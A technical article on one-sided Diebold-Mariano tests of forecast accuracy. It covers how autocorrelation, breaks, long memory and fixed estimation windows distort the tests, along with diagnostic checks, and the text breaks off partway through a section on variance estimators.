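# One-sided Diebold-Mariano tests when the loss differential is not covariance stationary or has long memory

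## The one-sided Diebold-Mariano test and what it assumes

The Diebold-Mariano test assesses whether one forecast is more accurate than another. The econometricians Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published it in 1995, and the review *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) calls it probably the most commonly used tool for this purpose. Even if two forecasts are equally good, one will nearly always have a smaller average error over a finite record because of chance. The test compares the observed gap in average error with the gap that chance alone would tend to produce.

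*Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) gives an example with two sets of U.S. inflation forecasts. Forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters have a mean squared error of 1.80, and forecasts from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds have a mean squared error of 1.92. How strongly this suggests that the survey is more accurate beyond this sample depends on how much the difference between the two squared errors varies from period to period, and on the number of periods.

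The calculation uses only the forecast errors, so the person running the test need not know whether the forecasts came from a model, a survey, a market or somebody's judgement. Diebold stresses that he and Mariano meant the test for comparing forecasts, and he thinks much of the later literature was wrong to use it to choose between models.

### The loss differential and the statistic

Call the forecast already in use, or the simple one that any serious method ought to beat, the benchmark. Call the forecast under trial the candidate. A loss function $L$ turns each forecast error into a cost. Squared error is the usual choice, but absolute error works too, and so does a lopsided function for a user who suffers more from forecasts that are too low than from forecasts that are too high. The loss differential at time $t$ is the benchmark's loss minus the candidate's:

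$$d_t = L(e^{B}_t) - L(e^{C}_t).$$

A positive loss differential means the candidate did better in that period. Authors differ on the order of subtraction, so a reader has to check it before interpreting the sign of a published statistic.

Over an evaluation period of $T$ observations, the test statistic is the average loss differential divided by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{T}}.$$

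Here $\hat\sigma^2$ estimates the long-run variance of $d_t$, which measures the noise in the average and accounts for the series' dependence over time. Diebold describes the test as a z-test of whether the mean of an observed series is zero. In practice one can regress $d_t$ on a constant and use the t-statistic, provided the standard error allows for autocorrelation.

### The one-sided null and its boundary

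The one-sided null hypothesis is that the expected loss differential $\mu$ is at most zero, meaning the candidate is no better than the benchmark. The alternative is $\mu > 0$. If $\mu = 0$ and the sample is large, $DM$ should follow a standard normal distribution and exceed 1.645 with probability 5%. The one-sided test at the 5% level therefore rejects when $DM > 1.645$.

The two-sided version tests $\mu = 0$ against a difference in either direction, and rejects at the 5% level when $DM$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A statistic of 1.8 has a one-sided p-value of 0.036 and a two-sided p-value of 0.072, so only the one-sided test rejects at 5%. Most software prints the two-sided p-value. The one-sided p-value is half of it when the statistic is positive, and one minus half of it when the statistic is negative. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* recommends computing the p-values of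 both one-sided tests, since together they show which forecast is ahead. But a user who runs both at 5% and reports whichever one rejects has a 10% chance of finding a difference between two equally accurate forecasts, so the user has to choose the candidate before looking at the data.

The one-sided null covers a range of values of $\mu$, each with its own rejection probability, and the size of the test is the largest of these. If the candidate is worse than the benchmark by exactly one standard error of the mean, the statistic centres on −1 and exceeds 1.645 only 0.4% of the time. The probability rises as $\mu$ approaches zero and reaches 5% at $\mu = 0$, where the two forecasts are equally accurate. If the test rejects no more than 5% of the time there, the same is true for every worse candidate.

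Most published simulations use two-sided tests. They simulate equal accuracy, which is also the boundary of the one-sided null, so they also give one-sided rejection rates if the statistic's distribution is symmetric about zero. The one-sided rate at a nominal 5% is then half the two-sided rate at a nominal 10%, because both tests use the cut-off 1.645. Halving the two-sided rate at a nominal 5% gives the one-sided rate at 2.5%.

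Power is the probability of rejecting a false null, which here means detecting a candidate that is better. It depends on the ratio of $\mu$ to the standard error $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. The one-sided test has a power of about 26% when the true advantage is one standard error and 64% when it is two. Power reaches 80% at about 2.5 standard errors.

### The long-run variance

All these figures assume that the denominator is right. For independent observations, the variance of a sample mean is the variance of one observation divided by $T$. Loss differentials are often not independent, because a candidate that beat the benchmark this month tends to beat it next month too. Each new observation then partly repeats the last one, so the sample holds less information than its length suggests.

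The variance of a sum contains a covariance for every pair of terms. Write $\gamma(k)$ for the autocovariance at lag $k$, meaning the covariance between $d_t$ and $d_{t-k}$. Collecting the pairs by lag gives the long-run variance, the limit of $T$ times the variance of the sample mean:

$$\sigma^2 = \lim_{T\to\infty} T\,\mathrm{var}(\bar d) = \gamma(0) + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma(k).$$

Some authors write the same quantity as $2\pi$ times the spectral density of $d_t$ at frequency zero.

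If the loss differential has an autocorrelation of 0.5 at lag one that halves with each further lag, its autocorrelations sum to 1, and its long-run variance is $1 + 2 = 3$ times its ordinary variance. A standard error that omits the autocorrelations is then too small by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73. The test statistic has a standard deviation of 1.73 instead of 1, so it exceeds 1.645 whenever a standard normal variable exceeds 0.95. The nominal 5% test therefore finds an equally good candidate superior about 17% of the time.

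The same arithmetic gives the following large-sample rates for other degrees of geometric decay.

| Autocorrelation at lag one | Long-run variance ÷ ordinary variance | One-sided rejection rate, nominal 5% | Two-sided rejection rate, nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 9% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 17% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 29% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 35% | 65% |

The one-sided rejection rate cannot exceed 50% here, because under equal accuracy the sample mean is negative half the time, and the test never rejects when the mean is negative. Negative autocorrelation lowers the rejection rate of a test that ignores it. At an autocorrelation of −0.3, the long-run variance is only 54% of the ordinary variance, and such a test rejects about 1% of the time.

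Diebold's inflation example shows how correcting for autocorrelation can change a result. With the bond-based forecast as the benchmark and the survey as the candidate, $\bar d = 1.92 - 1.80 = 0.12$. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 periods and that $d_t$ has a variance of 0.36. If the observations are treated as independent, the standard error is 0.06, the statistic is 2.0 and the one-sided p-value is 0.02. If the autocorrelation is 0.5 at lag one and decays geometrically, the standard error is 0.104, the statistic falls to 1.15 and the p-value rises to 0.12. Dependence also reduces power. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.12, the user would need about 155 independent observations, or about 464 dependent ones.

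Diebold and Lopez (1995) point out in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination* that the correction for autocorrelation can be large even when each autocorrelation is small, because the small terms accumulate. A series with an autocorrelation of 0.1 at each of the first twelve lags has a long-run variance 3.4 times its ordinary variance. In a sample of 100, each of those autocorrelations would be about the size of its standard error, so a plot of them might well look like noise.

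The user has to estimate $\sigma^2$ from the data, usually with a heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation consistent (HAC) estimator, which sums weighted sample autocovariances up to a chosen number of lags, called the bandwidth. Fixed-smoothing critical values are larger than 1.645 to allow for the error in that estimate.

### Assumption DM and Diebold's defence of it

Diebold states the conditions for the test in one place and calls them Assumption DM. There are three:

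- The loss differential has the same mean at every date, $E(d_t) = \mu$.
- The covariance between $d_t$ and $d_{t-k}$ depends on the lag $k$ and not on the date.
- The variance of $d_t$ is positive and finite.

A series that meets these conditions is covariance stationary. Diebold writes that if they hold and the forecasts are equally accurate, $DM$ has a standard normal limit and the user has nothing more to do. He concedes that everything depends on the assumption and offers four arguments for making it.

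He begins with George Box's remark that all models are false but some are useful. No economic series is exactly covariance stationary, and the assumption only has to be a good approximation. His example is a forecasting model whose coefficients are re-estimated as the sample grows. The distribution of the loss differential shifts as the coefficients settle, but the shift may be too small to matter. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain which departures matter. The test uses only the mean loss differential and its standard error. A change that affects neither is harmless even if it is obvious on a plot, while a slow drift that is hard to see can make the standard error unreliable.

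Diebold also argues that a good forecaster's errors should have little persistence, because if past errors helped to predict the next one, the forecaster could have used them. Diebold and Lopez state that, under squared-error loss, the errors of an optimal $k$-step-ahead forecast are correlated over at most $k-1$ lags, so optimal one-step errors are serially uncorrelated. Real forecasts fall short of the optimum, but Diebold regards a forecast error that wanders without limit as an extreme case.

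A loss differential involves two forecasts, and often only one of them is good. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, compare a simple autoregressive forecast of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%. The constant forecast's error is inflation minus 2, so it is as persistent as inflation, and this makes the loss differential persistent too. At short horizons the test fails to reject equal accuracy even though the constant forecast is less accurate. Coroneo and Iacone call this perverse, since it may be harder to show that a good forecast is significantly better than a poor one than to show that it is significantly better than one nearly as good. They also note that a forecast can be optimal under one loss function and still have correlated errors when evaluated under another.

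The argument also has a smaller gap. Uncorrelated errors can have persistent magnitudes, as when calm and turbulent periods alternate, and Diebold and Lopez note this for optimal forecasts. Suppose both forecasts' losses rise and fall with a common volatility. The autocovariances of $d_t$ are then proportional to $\mu^2$. They vanish at the boundary $\mu = 0$, so this kind of persistence does not affect the size of the test, and it lowers power only when $\mu \neq 0$.

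Diebold's third argument concerns nonstationarity that the two forecasts share. Forecasters draw on overlapping information and get surprised by the same events. If both losses contain the same wandering component $x_t$, so that

$$L(e^B_t) = x_t + \varepsilon^B_t, \qquad L(e^C_t) = x_t + \varepsilon^C_t,$$

then subtraction removes it, and $d_t = \varepsilon^B_t - \varepsilon^C_t$ is stationary although neither loss is. The cancellation has to be one for one. If the candidate's loss contains only $0.9\,x_t$, a tenth of the wandering component stays in the loss differential, and in a long enough sample it will dominate. Kruse, Leschinski and Will (2016), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy under Long Memory*, work this out for squared loss when the target series is itself persistent. The persistence can cancel when both forecasts are unbiased and move one for one with the target's persistent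 component, whereas biased forecasts generally pass it on. The constant 2% forecast does not move at all, so here there is nothing for the candidate to cancel.

Diebold thinks the most important argument is that the assumption can be checked. A user can plot the loss differential, look at its autocorrelations and spectrum, and test it for unit roots, trends and structural breaks.

In a footnote he adds that apparent breaks need not violate the assumption if they have what he calls a "stationary rhythm", as when a process switches at random between a few regimes with fixed probabilities. Suppose the candidate's expected advantage is +1 in one regime and −1 in the other, and that each regime carries over to the next period with probability 0.95. The unconditional expected loss differential is then zero at every date, and the regime part of the series has autocorrelation $0.9^k$ at lag $k$.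 On this description, the apparent breaks are short-memory dependence, and the long-run variance of the regime part is 19 times its ordinary variance.

Recurring regime changes help only if the sample is long enough to include many of them. Regimes in this example last 20 periods on average, so an evaluation period of 400 observations contains about 20 regimes, which can be used to estimate how much they vary. An evaluation period of 40 observations contains only about two, and a user who has seen two regimes cannot distinguish recurring changes from a single permanent break.

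### Covariance stationarity is not the condition that matters

*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* says that the test requires only covariance stationarity, and adds in a footnote, citing Diebold, that this condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary. Covariance stationarity is in fact neither necessary nor sufficient.

A simple counterexample is a candidate model whose coefficients were estimated once, on early data, and never updated. The estimation error is a random draw that affects every forecast. Averaged over all possible draws, the expected loss differential could be zero, with constant variance and autocovariances that depend only on the lag, so that all three conditions hold. But the autocovariances do not decay to zero, because every observation contains the same draw, and the sample mean converges to the value for that draw instead of to zero. Coroneo and Iacone mention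 an example of this type by McCracken (2020). Someone who cares only about these particular coefficients can reasonably treat the draw as fixed. The mean is then not zero, and the test is right to detect it. The three conditions do not distinguish between these two interpretations.

Long memory is the more common case. A long-memory series has autocovariances that decay like a power of the lag, $k^{2\delta-1}$, where the memory parameter $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1/2. Its mean is constant, its variance is finite and its autocovariances depend only on the lag, so it satisfies Assumption DM in full. But the autocovariances decay so slowly that their sum is infinite, and so is the long-run variance. The standard error of the mean shrinks like $T^{\delta-1/2}$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$. With $\delta = 0.3$, quadrupling the sample cuts the standard error by a factor of only 1.3, instead of the usual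 2. The spread of $\sqrt T\,\bar d$ therefore grows without bound as $T$ increases, and no normal limit exists.

Assumption DM omits short memory, the condition that the autocovariances die out fast enough to have a finite sum. Diebold and Lopez included it in their earlier survey, where they ask for a loss differential that is "covariance stationary, short-memory". Perhaps the later statement left it out because most economists at the time assumed that a stationary series had short memory.

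The test can also fail because the long-run variance is zero. Assumption DM allows this, since it requires the variance of $d_t$ to be positive but not the long-run variance. For example, if $d_t = u_t - u_{t-1}$ for independent shocks $u_t$, the sum of $d_1, \dots, d_T$ is $u_T - u_0$, and the long-run variance is zero. Loss differentials like this are rare in practice, but the example shows that the relevant variance is that of the sample mean.

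The test can be valid without covariance stationarity. Suppose the loss differential has mean zero, no autocorrelation, and a variance of 1 in the first half of the evaluation period and 4 in the second. This breaks the second condition, because the covariance at lag zero depends on the date. The variance of the sample mean is the average variance, 2.5, divided by $T$. The sample variance also tends to 2.5, because it averages over the same dates, so the estimated standard error is right in a large sample. A central limit theorem for observations with unequal variances then applies, and the test rejects 5% of the time.

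Variances that change are the normal state of affairs under squared loss. Let $b_t$ and $c_t$ be the benchmark and candidate forecasts of $y_t$. Then

$$d_t = (y_t-b_t)^2 - (y_t-c_t)^2 = 2\,(c_t-b_t)\left(y_t - \frac{b_t+c_t}{2}\right).$$

Under squared-error loss, the loss differential is twice the difference between the forecasts times the difference between the outcome and the forecasts' midpoint. It is therefore tiny when the forecasts nearly agree and can be large when they disagree. There is little reason to expect its variance to be constant unless the forecasts disagree by about the same amount over time.

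Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, prove that a large-sample test is valid without assuming stationarity. They argue that the processes that generate economic series change as laws, technologies and measurement methods change. Instead of stationarity, they require that dependence between distant observations fades fast enough (mixing), that moments somewhat higher than the variance stay bounded, and that the average variance stays away from zero. In a footnote, they add that they assume short memory, which excludes unit roots.

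Their theorem concerns a stricter null than the usual one, which requires only that the expected loss differential be zero on average. The stricter null requires it to be zero at every date, given what the forecasters knew at the time. The mean therefore cannot change under this null, so the theorem covers a changing variance but not a changing mean. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, examine when two forecasts could satisfy this null.

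Giacomini and White also ran a simulation that closely fits the formula above. They took two forecasts from monthly U.S. consumer price data, a rolling average and a first-order autoregression, and generated each outcome as the midpoint of the two forecasts plus normal noise. The loss differential then has mean zero at every date and a variance that changes with the squared gap between the forecasts. Over 10,000 replications for each of several estimation windows and noise levels, their test held its nominal 10% size reasonably well and tended, if anything, to reject slightly too rarely. These are not one-sided rejection rates, because the test is not directional and also used the previous loss differential as a predictor, but they support the theorem at sample lengths available in macroeconomics.

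### The limit theorem the test relies on

What the normal cut-off needs is a central limit theorem for the mean of the loss differential:

$$\sqrt{T}\,(\bar d - \bar\mu) \to N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad 0 < \sigma^2 < \infty,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the expected loss differentials over the evaluation period. Coroneo and Iacone state this condition, for a constant mean, alongside stationarity and weak dependence. The user also needs an estimate $\hat\sigma^2$ that converges to the same $\sigma^2$, or else critical values that allow for its failure to converge. Covariance stationarity with short memory is one route to the theorem, though not quite a complete one. A finite sum of autocovariances settles the variance of the mean, but normality takes a further restriction on dependence, such as mixing or a linear structure with independent shocks. Changing variance with mixing is another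 route.

Three departures cause most of the trouble in practice, and they hit different parts of the statistic.

If the mean loss differential changes over time, as when the candidate is better in some years and worse in others, $\hat\sigma^2$ can be distorted even when the limit theorem for $\bar d$ still holds. Deviations from the overall average keep the same sign for long stretches, which appears in the variance estimate as strong autocorrelation. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024) study the test in this setting in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*. *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification* (2021) uses the Diebold-Mariano test to illustrate how nonstationarity distorts long-run variance estimates.

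If the mean of the loss differential is constant, a variance that changes over time does not invalidate the basic test in large samples. It can make the refinements inaccurate, because standard fixed-smoothing critical values are derived assuming that the noise accumulates evenly over the evaluation period.

Under long memory, the spread of $\sqrt{T}\,\bar d$ grows like $T^{\delta}$, while a HAC standard error built from $B$ lags grows only like $B^{\delta}$, so the statistic is too large by a factor of order $(T/B)^{\delta}$. With $\delta = 0.3$, 1,000 observations and 10 lags, that factor is roughly four. Kruse and colleagues prove that the rejection rate of the two-sided test under equal accuracy tends to 100% as the sample grows. If the statistic's distribution is symmetric about zero, the one-sided rate therefore tends to 50%. The test can also be unreliable under short memory when the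 sample is short. Coroneo and Iacone point out that an autoregressive series with a coefficient close to one may pass as weakly dependent in a very large sample, but behaves more like a unit-root series in the samples that macroeconomic forecasters have.

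## Checking the loss differential before testing

Diebold defends his assumption of covariance stationarity mainly by arguing that users can check it. He lists the tools but doesn't discuss how much each can detect in a short evaluation period. It makes sense to start with plots, because a break or an outlier distorts every later statistic, and to leave the memory parameter until last. Most of the examples here use an evaluation period of 200 observations.

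### Plots and autocorrelations

A plot of $d_t$ against time shows outliers, changes in variance and long runs on one side of zero. Under squared loss, a plot of the gap between the two forecasts also helps, because that gap is a factor of $d_t$. A large spike in $d_t$ may only mean that the forecasts disagreed a lot in that period.

Shifts in the mean are hard to spot in a noisy series and easier to spot in its cumulative sum,

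$$S_k = \sum_{t=1}^{k}(d_t - \bar d),$$

which starts and ends near zero. The curve rises while the candidate is beating its own average and falls while it is doing worse. A single shift in the mean produces a tent or a valley with its corner at the break, and a single outlier produces a vertical jump. The sum of pure noise also wanders in long swings, so the plot needs reference lines at $\pm 1.36\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{T}$, where $\hat\sigma^2$ estimates the long-run variance. If the mean is constant and memory is short, the curve crosses those lines in about 5% of large samples. A break inflates $\hat\sigma$ and so pushes the lines outwards, which makes the check less sensitive to breaks.

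The next check is the sample autocorrelations, which can show strong dependence at short lags and roughly how far it extends. This helps in judging whether a bandwidth is adequate. With 200 independent observations, about 95% of the sample autocorrelations should lie within ±0.14.

The sample autocorrelations of the loss differential are a poor guide to long memory because they use deviations from the sample mean, which sum to zero. As a result, the sample autocorrelations over all positive lags add up to exactly −1/2, whatever the process. Subtracting the mean also removes some of the slow movement that defines long memory. In the simplest long-memory model with $\delta = 0.3$, the true autocorrelation at lag 20 is 0.13, but in a sample of 200 its estimate averages about 0.02. A plot of the sample autocorrelations would suggest that the dependence had died out by lag 20.

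### Tests for unit roots, stationarity and breaks

In a series with a unit root, shocks never fade and the sample mean does not converge. Coroneo and Iacone recommend a unit-root test as an early warning. The augmented Dickey-Fuller test takes a unit root as its null hypothesis, so a rejection is evidence against one, but the test has low power. In their euro-area comparison, with 44 quarterly observations, it rejected a unit root at the 5% level for only two of 16 loss differentials. It also failed to reject for most of the autoregressive model's forecast errors. They attributed this to low power and concluded that the errors were persistent but perhaps without a unit root.

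The KPSS test reverses the hypotheses. Its null is a constant mean with short memory, and it rejects when the cumulative sum of deviations from the sample mean is, on average, too far from zero. The two tests are more useful together than either is alone.

| Dickey-Fuller rejects a unit root | KPSS rejects short memory | What the series is consistent with |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Constant mean and short memory |
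| Yes | Yes | Long memory, or a moderate break in the mean |
| No | Yes | A unit root, dependence close to one, or a large break |
| No | No | Almost anything, because the sample is too short |

A test for a break in the mean compares the averages before and after every possible break date, or uses the largest value of the cumulative sum, and it has its own critical values to allow for the search. It reliably detects only large shifts. If the mean of 200 independent observations changes halfway through, even an analyst who knows the date needs a change of about 0.40 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The one-sided Diebold-Mariano test on all 200 observations has the same chance of detecting an average advantage of only 0.18 standard deviations. A candidate whose advantage fell from 0.38 to −0.02 standard deviations would therefore have at least a one-in-five chance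 of passing the break check, and it would probably win the comparison even though it was no longer better.

### Estimating the memory parameter

The local Whittle estimator measures $\delta$ from the slowest cycles in the series. The periodogram $I(\lambda_j)$ gives the strength of the cycle at frequency $\lambda_j = 2\pi j/T$, which completes $j$ turns during the evaluation period. Under long memory it rises like $\lambda^{-2\delta}$, on average, as the frequency approaches zero. Multiplying it by $\lambda^{2\delta}$ flattens it again, and the estimator picks the $\delta$ that makes the lowest $m$ frequencies as flat as possible. It minimises

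$$\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda_j^{2\delta}I(\lambda_j)\right) - \frac{2\delta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\lambda_j .$$

Peter Robinson showed in 1995 that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, with standard error $1/(2\sqrt m)$, where $m$ is the number of frequencies used. The number of observations, $T$, affects the standard error only through $m$. A common rule sets $m$ to $T^{0.65}$. For 200 observations, this gives 31 frequencies, which cover cycles of about 6.5 periods and longer, and a standard error of 0.09.

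An estimate of 0.15 for $\delta$ has a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.33, which includes zero. A one-sided 5% test of $\delta = 0$ would narrowly reject, since the estimate is 1.67 standard errors above zero and the critical value is 1.645. If the true $\delta$ is 0.15, that test rejects only about half the time. Raising the rejection rate to 80% requires 69 frequencies, or about 675 observations.

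Even a $\delta$ of 0.15 inflates the Diebold-Mariano statistic by a factor of about $(200/5)^{0.15} = 1.7$ with 200 observations and a HAC estimate that uses 5 lags. By the same arithmetic as for geometric decay, the one-sided test at a nominal 5% level then finds an equally good candidate superior about 17% of the time.

Short-memory dependence also biases the estimate. A first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.5 has $\delta = 0$, but its spectrum slopes downwards over the 31 lowest frequencies, so by the formula the estimates centre on about 0.17. An estimate of 0.15 is therefore consistent with an ordinary short-memory series. Cutting $m$ to 14 reduces the bias but raises the standard error to 0.13. If the loss differential instead consists of a long-memory component plus a lot of independent noise, the estimate tends to be too low.

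With a few hundred observations, the estimator can identify severe long memory but little else. An estimated $\delta$ of 0.4 is a clear warning, but an estimate near zero doesn't rule out a true $\delta$ that would triple the size of the test.

### Why breaks and long memory look alike

If 200 independent observations shift upwards by one standard deviation halfway through, the sample autocorrelations start near 0.2 and decline slowly, reaching 0.14 at lag 20. The shift adds a lot of power at the lowest frequencies and almost none elsewhere, so the local Whittle estimate of the memory parameter with 31 frequencies centres on roughly 0.3, even though the series does not have long memory.

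A stationary long-memory series can also appear to have changed level, because it makes long, irregular swings and a sample may contain only one or two of them. Zhang, Gabrys and Kokoszka (2007), in *Discriminating between Long Memory and Volatility Shifts*, review evidence that tests for long memory typically reject when the series has a break, and that many break tests reject when it has long memory. Diebold and Inoue (2001) showed that a process that switches between levels is easily mistaken for a long-memory process if only a few switches occur in the sample.

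Zhang and colleagues implement a test for telling the two apart. Its null hypothesis is a single break in the mean plus short memory, and its alternative is long memory. The steps are as follows:

1. Find the date at which the cumulative sum $S_k$ is furthest from zero, and split the series there.
2. In each part, subtract that part's own mean and compute the new cumulative sum.
3. Divide the largest absolute value of each sum by $\hat\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the length of the part and $\hat\sigma^2$ is its own estimate of the long-run variance.
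4. Take the larger of the two results. Reject the break model at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.48, and at the 10% level if it exceeds 1.36.

Splitting the loss differential at a suspected break leaves two parts that look stable if the break was the only problem, but each part still drifts for long stretches if the series has long memory.

The long-run variance is the weak point here too. Zhang and colleagues found that a standard data-driven bandwidth was too long and made the test reject far too rarely, so they shortened it by a factor that depends on the sample size, the break date and the direction of the change. They tuned this rule for the squared daily returns of shares, using series of 631 to 2,021 observations, and it may not suit a loss differential. With 200 observations, each part might have only 100, and a failure to reject would be weak evidence for a break. Even on long series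 the results were unstable, and the test sometimes favoured a break in one period and long memory in another for the same asset.

A loss differential may have both long memory and level shifts. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of inflation in the G7 countries in which allowing for level shifts reduced the apparent memory in some countries. That reduction may not reflect real shifts, because removing an estimated break lowers the estimate of $\delta$ even when the series has no break. This happens because the break date is estimated to fall where a break absorbs the largest swing in the series.

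An analyst who cannot tell from the data whether the loss differential has a break or long memory can run one test that is valid under a break and another that is valid under long memory, and declare the candidate better only if both reject at the 5% level. This is equivalent to reporting the larger p-value. If the series has a break, the break-robust test rejects a true null at most 5% of the time, so both tests reject together no more often than that. The same holds under long memory. Requiring both rejections lowers power, but the analyst doesn't have to determine which feature the series has.

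### Choosing the test after looking at the data

The checks use the same data as the test, so choosing a test based on their results changes the size of the overall procedure. Suppose an analyst estimates the memory parameter $\delta$, switches to a long-memory test if the estimate is significantly positive, and otherwise runs the ordinary test. If the true $\delta$ is 0.15 and there are 200 observations, the analyst will switch about half the time. If the two stages were independent, the overall one-sided size would be about 11%, halfway between 5% for the long-memory test and 17% for the ordinary test.

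The check and the test are probably not independent, and the dependence makes the test less reliable. A low estimate of $\delta$ often means the slow cycles happened to be weak in this sample. The HAC estimate depends on many of the same cycles, so it tends to be too small in the samples that pass the check.

Choosing among results is more harmful than choosing among tests. Someone who splits the evaluation period in two, tests each half at 5% and reports the better result has nearly a 10% chance of finding an equally accurate candidate superior. Searching over all split dates raises the chance further. Analysts may also be tempted to pick the bandwidth that gives the better result, since the choice of bandwidth decided several of Coroneo and Iacone's inflation comparisons. The R package ForeComp, by Shin and Schor (2026), can plot how a result changes with the bandwidth. Such a plot is a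 fair way to report how fragile a conclusion is, if the analyst fixed the bandwidth for the main result beforehand.

Before seeing any losses, the analyst should write down:

- the benchmark, the candidate, the loss function and the evaluation dates
- the variance estimator, its bandwidth rule and the critical values
- the second test that will accompany the first if the checks raise doubts, and the rule for combining them

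Under the last item, a bad diagnostic can only add a condition for rejection. If the first test must reject in any case, the checks cannot raise the size above that of the first test alone.

Another option is to run the checks on earlier data and save the evaluation period for the test. If no earlier losses exist, this means splitting the sample, which reduces power. A one-sided test with 80% power on the full sample has about 55% power on half of it.

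### A dependence that the checks miss

A loss differential can pass every check above and still give a test whose size approaches 68%. This can happen when a candidate's coefficients are estimated once and never updated, as in Michael McCracken's example in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (2020). An earlier working paper, *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Some Simulation Evidence* (2019), contains the algebra and the simulations.

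The outcome is $y_t = \mu + \varepsilon_t$, where the shocks are independent and normal with variance $\sigma^2$. The benchmark always forecasts zero. The candidate forecasts the mean of the first $R$ observations, $\bar y_R$, and never updates it. This is a fixed estimation window. Under squared loss, the loss differential in the evaluation period is

$$d_t = 2\bar y_R\,\varepsilon_t + \left[\mu^2 - (\bar y_R - \mu)^2\right].$$

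The term in brackets is the benchmark's loss from ignoring $\mu$ minus the candidate's loss from misestimating it. The expected squared estimation error is $\sigma^2/R$. McCracken sets $\mu = \sigma/\sqrt R$, so the bracketed term averages zero across possible samples, and the null of equal accuracy holds at every date. The differential $d_t$ has constant variance and an autocovariance of $2\sigma^4/R^2$ at every lag.

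The average loss differential converges to the value the bracketed term takes in the sample, so the statistic diverges. It goes to plus infinity if the estimation error is smaller than $\mu$, which happens with probability 68%, and to minus infinity otherwise. The two-sided rejection rate therefore tends to 100% and the one-sided rate to 68%.

McCracken simulated the two-sided test, whereas the one-sided rates in this table are derived. Here $Z$ is the estimation error divided by its standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt R$. The statistic centres on $\tfrac12\sqrt{T/R}\,(1-Z)$ when $Z > -1$, and on minus that amount otherwise. Averaging over $Z$, with the noise variance treated as known, gives the last column. The same calculation reproduces McCracken's two-sided rate of 70% at 1,000 observations.

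| Evaluation observations ($R = 25$) | Two-sided rejection rate, nominal 5% (simulated) | One-sided rejection rate, nominal 5% (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15% | 10% |
| 75 | 24% | 17% |
| 175 | 39% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 52% |
| Limit | 100% | 68% |

The checks miss this because, conditional on the first 25 observations, the $d_t$ are independent with constant mean and variance. The plot looks like noise, the unit-root test rejects a unit root, and the series has no break. The true autocorrelation is only $1/(4R+1)$, or 0.01, at every lag, and subtracting the sample mean removes it. A researcher can spot the problem only by knowing how the forecasts were made.

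The example contradicts the claim by Giacomini and White that their theorem covers fixed windows. McCracken traces their error to a lemma about mixing that applies to functions of a fixed number of recent observations, whereas a forecast from a fixed window depends on observations that are further in the past each period.

Defenders of fixed windows have not answered this directly. Minchul Shin of the Philadelphia Fed, who discussed the working paper at a 2019 conference, argued that newer methods, such as fixed-smoothing critical values, would remove most of the size distortions. That is reasonable where the long-run variance is hard to estimate, but a better variance estimate cannot help when the average converges to the wrong value. Yamamoto and a co-author (2018) recommend fixed windows because they give the best power, but their recommendation is for tests of whether a single model's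 forecasts have deteriorated. Shin also counted 20 recent articles in the *International Journal of Forecasting* that used Diebold-Mariano-type tests, only one of which had a fixed window.

The best defence of fixed estimation windows is to change the null hypothesis. Giacomini and White's stricter null conditions on past data, including the estimation sample, so the expected loss differential given those data must be zero. In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Existence, Size, and Power* (2020), McCracken reports that fixed windows behave about as well as rolling ones under this null. But under squared loss, the null requires the expected outcome to always lie midway between the two forecasts. McCracken points out that if two banks' inflation forecasts satisfied this, expected inflation would have to equal the average of their forecasts every month. Zhu and Timmermann make a similar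 criticism and add that it does not apply to the unconditional null that most users of the Diebold-Mariano test have in mind.

If the user cares only about these particular coefficients, most of the rejections in the table are correct, because the candidate really is better in 68% of samples. But a fixed window gives only one draw of the estimation error, however long the evaluation period, which matters if the claim is that the estimation method is better on average.

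A rolling window re-estimates the mean from the latest $R$ observations, so the estimate changes as the window moves. In McCracken's simulations of one-step forecasts, this lowered the two-sided rejection rate to between 3% and 9%. However, a rolling window also makes the loss differentials correlated over $R-1$ lags, even for one-step forecasts, so the variance estimate has to allow for dependence over that many lags.

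## Autocorrelation: choosing the variance estimate and the critical value

To allow for autocorrelation in the loss differential, the user must choose how many autocovariances to include in the variance estimate and which critical value to use. Including too few usually makes the test statistic's denominator too small, while including many makes it noisy. The normal critical value of 1.645 doesn't account for that noise.

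### The rectangular estimate and its negative values

Because the errors of an optimal $h$-step-ahead forecast are correlated over at most $h-1$ lags, Diebold and Mariano's original estimate adds up that many sample autocovariances at full weight:

$$\hat\sigma^2_R = \hat\gamma(0) + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma(k), \qquad \hat\gamma(k) = \frac1T\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t-k}-\bar d).$$

For one-step forecasts this is just the sample variance, so the test makes no allowance for autocorrelation at all.

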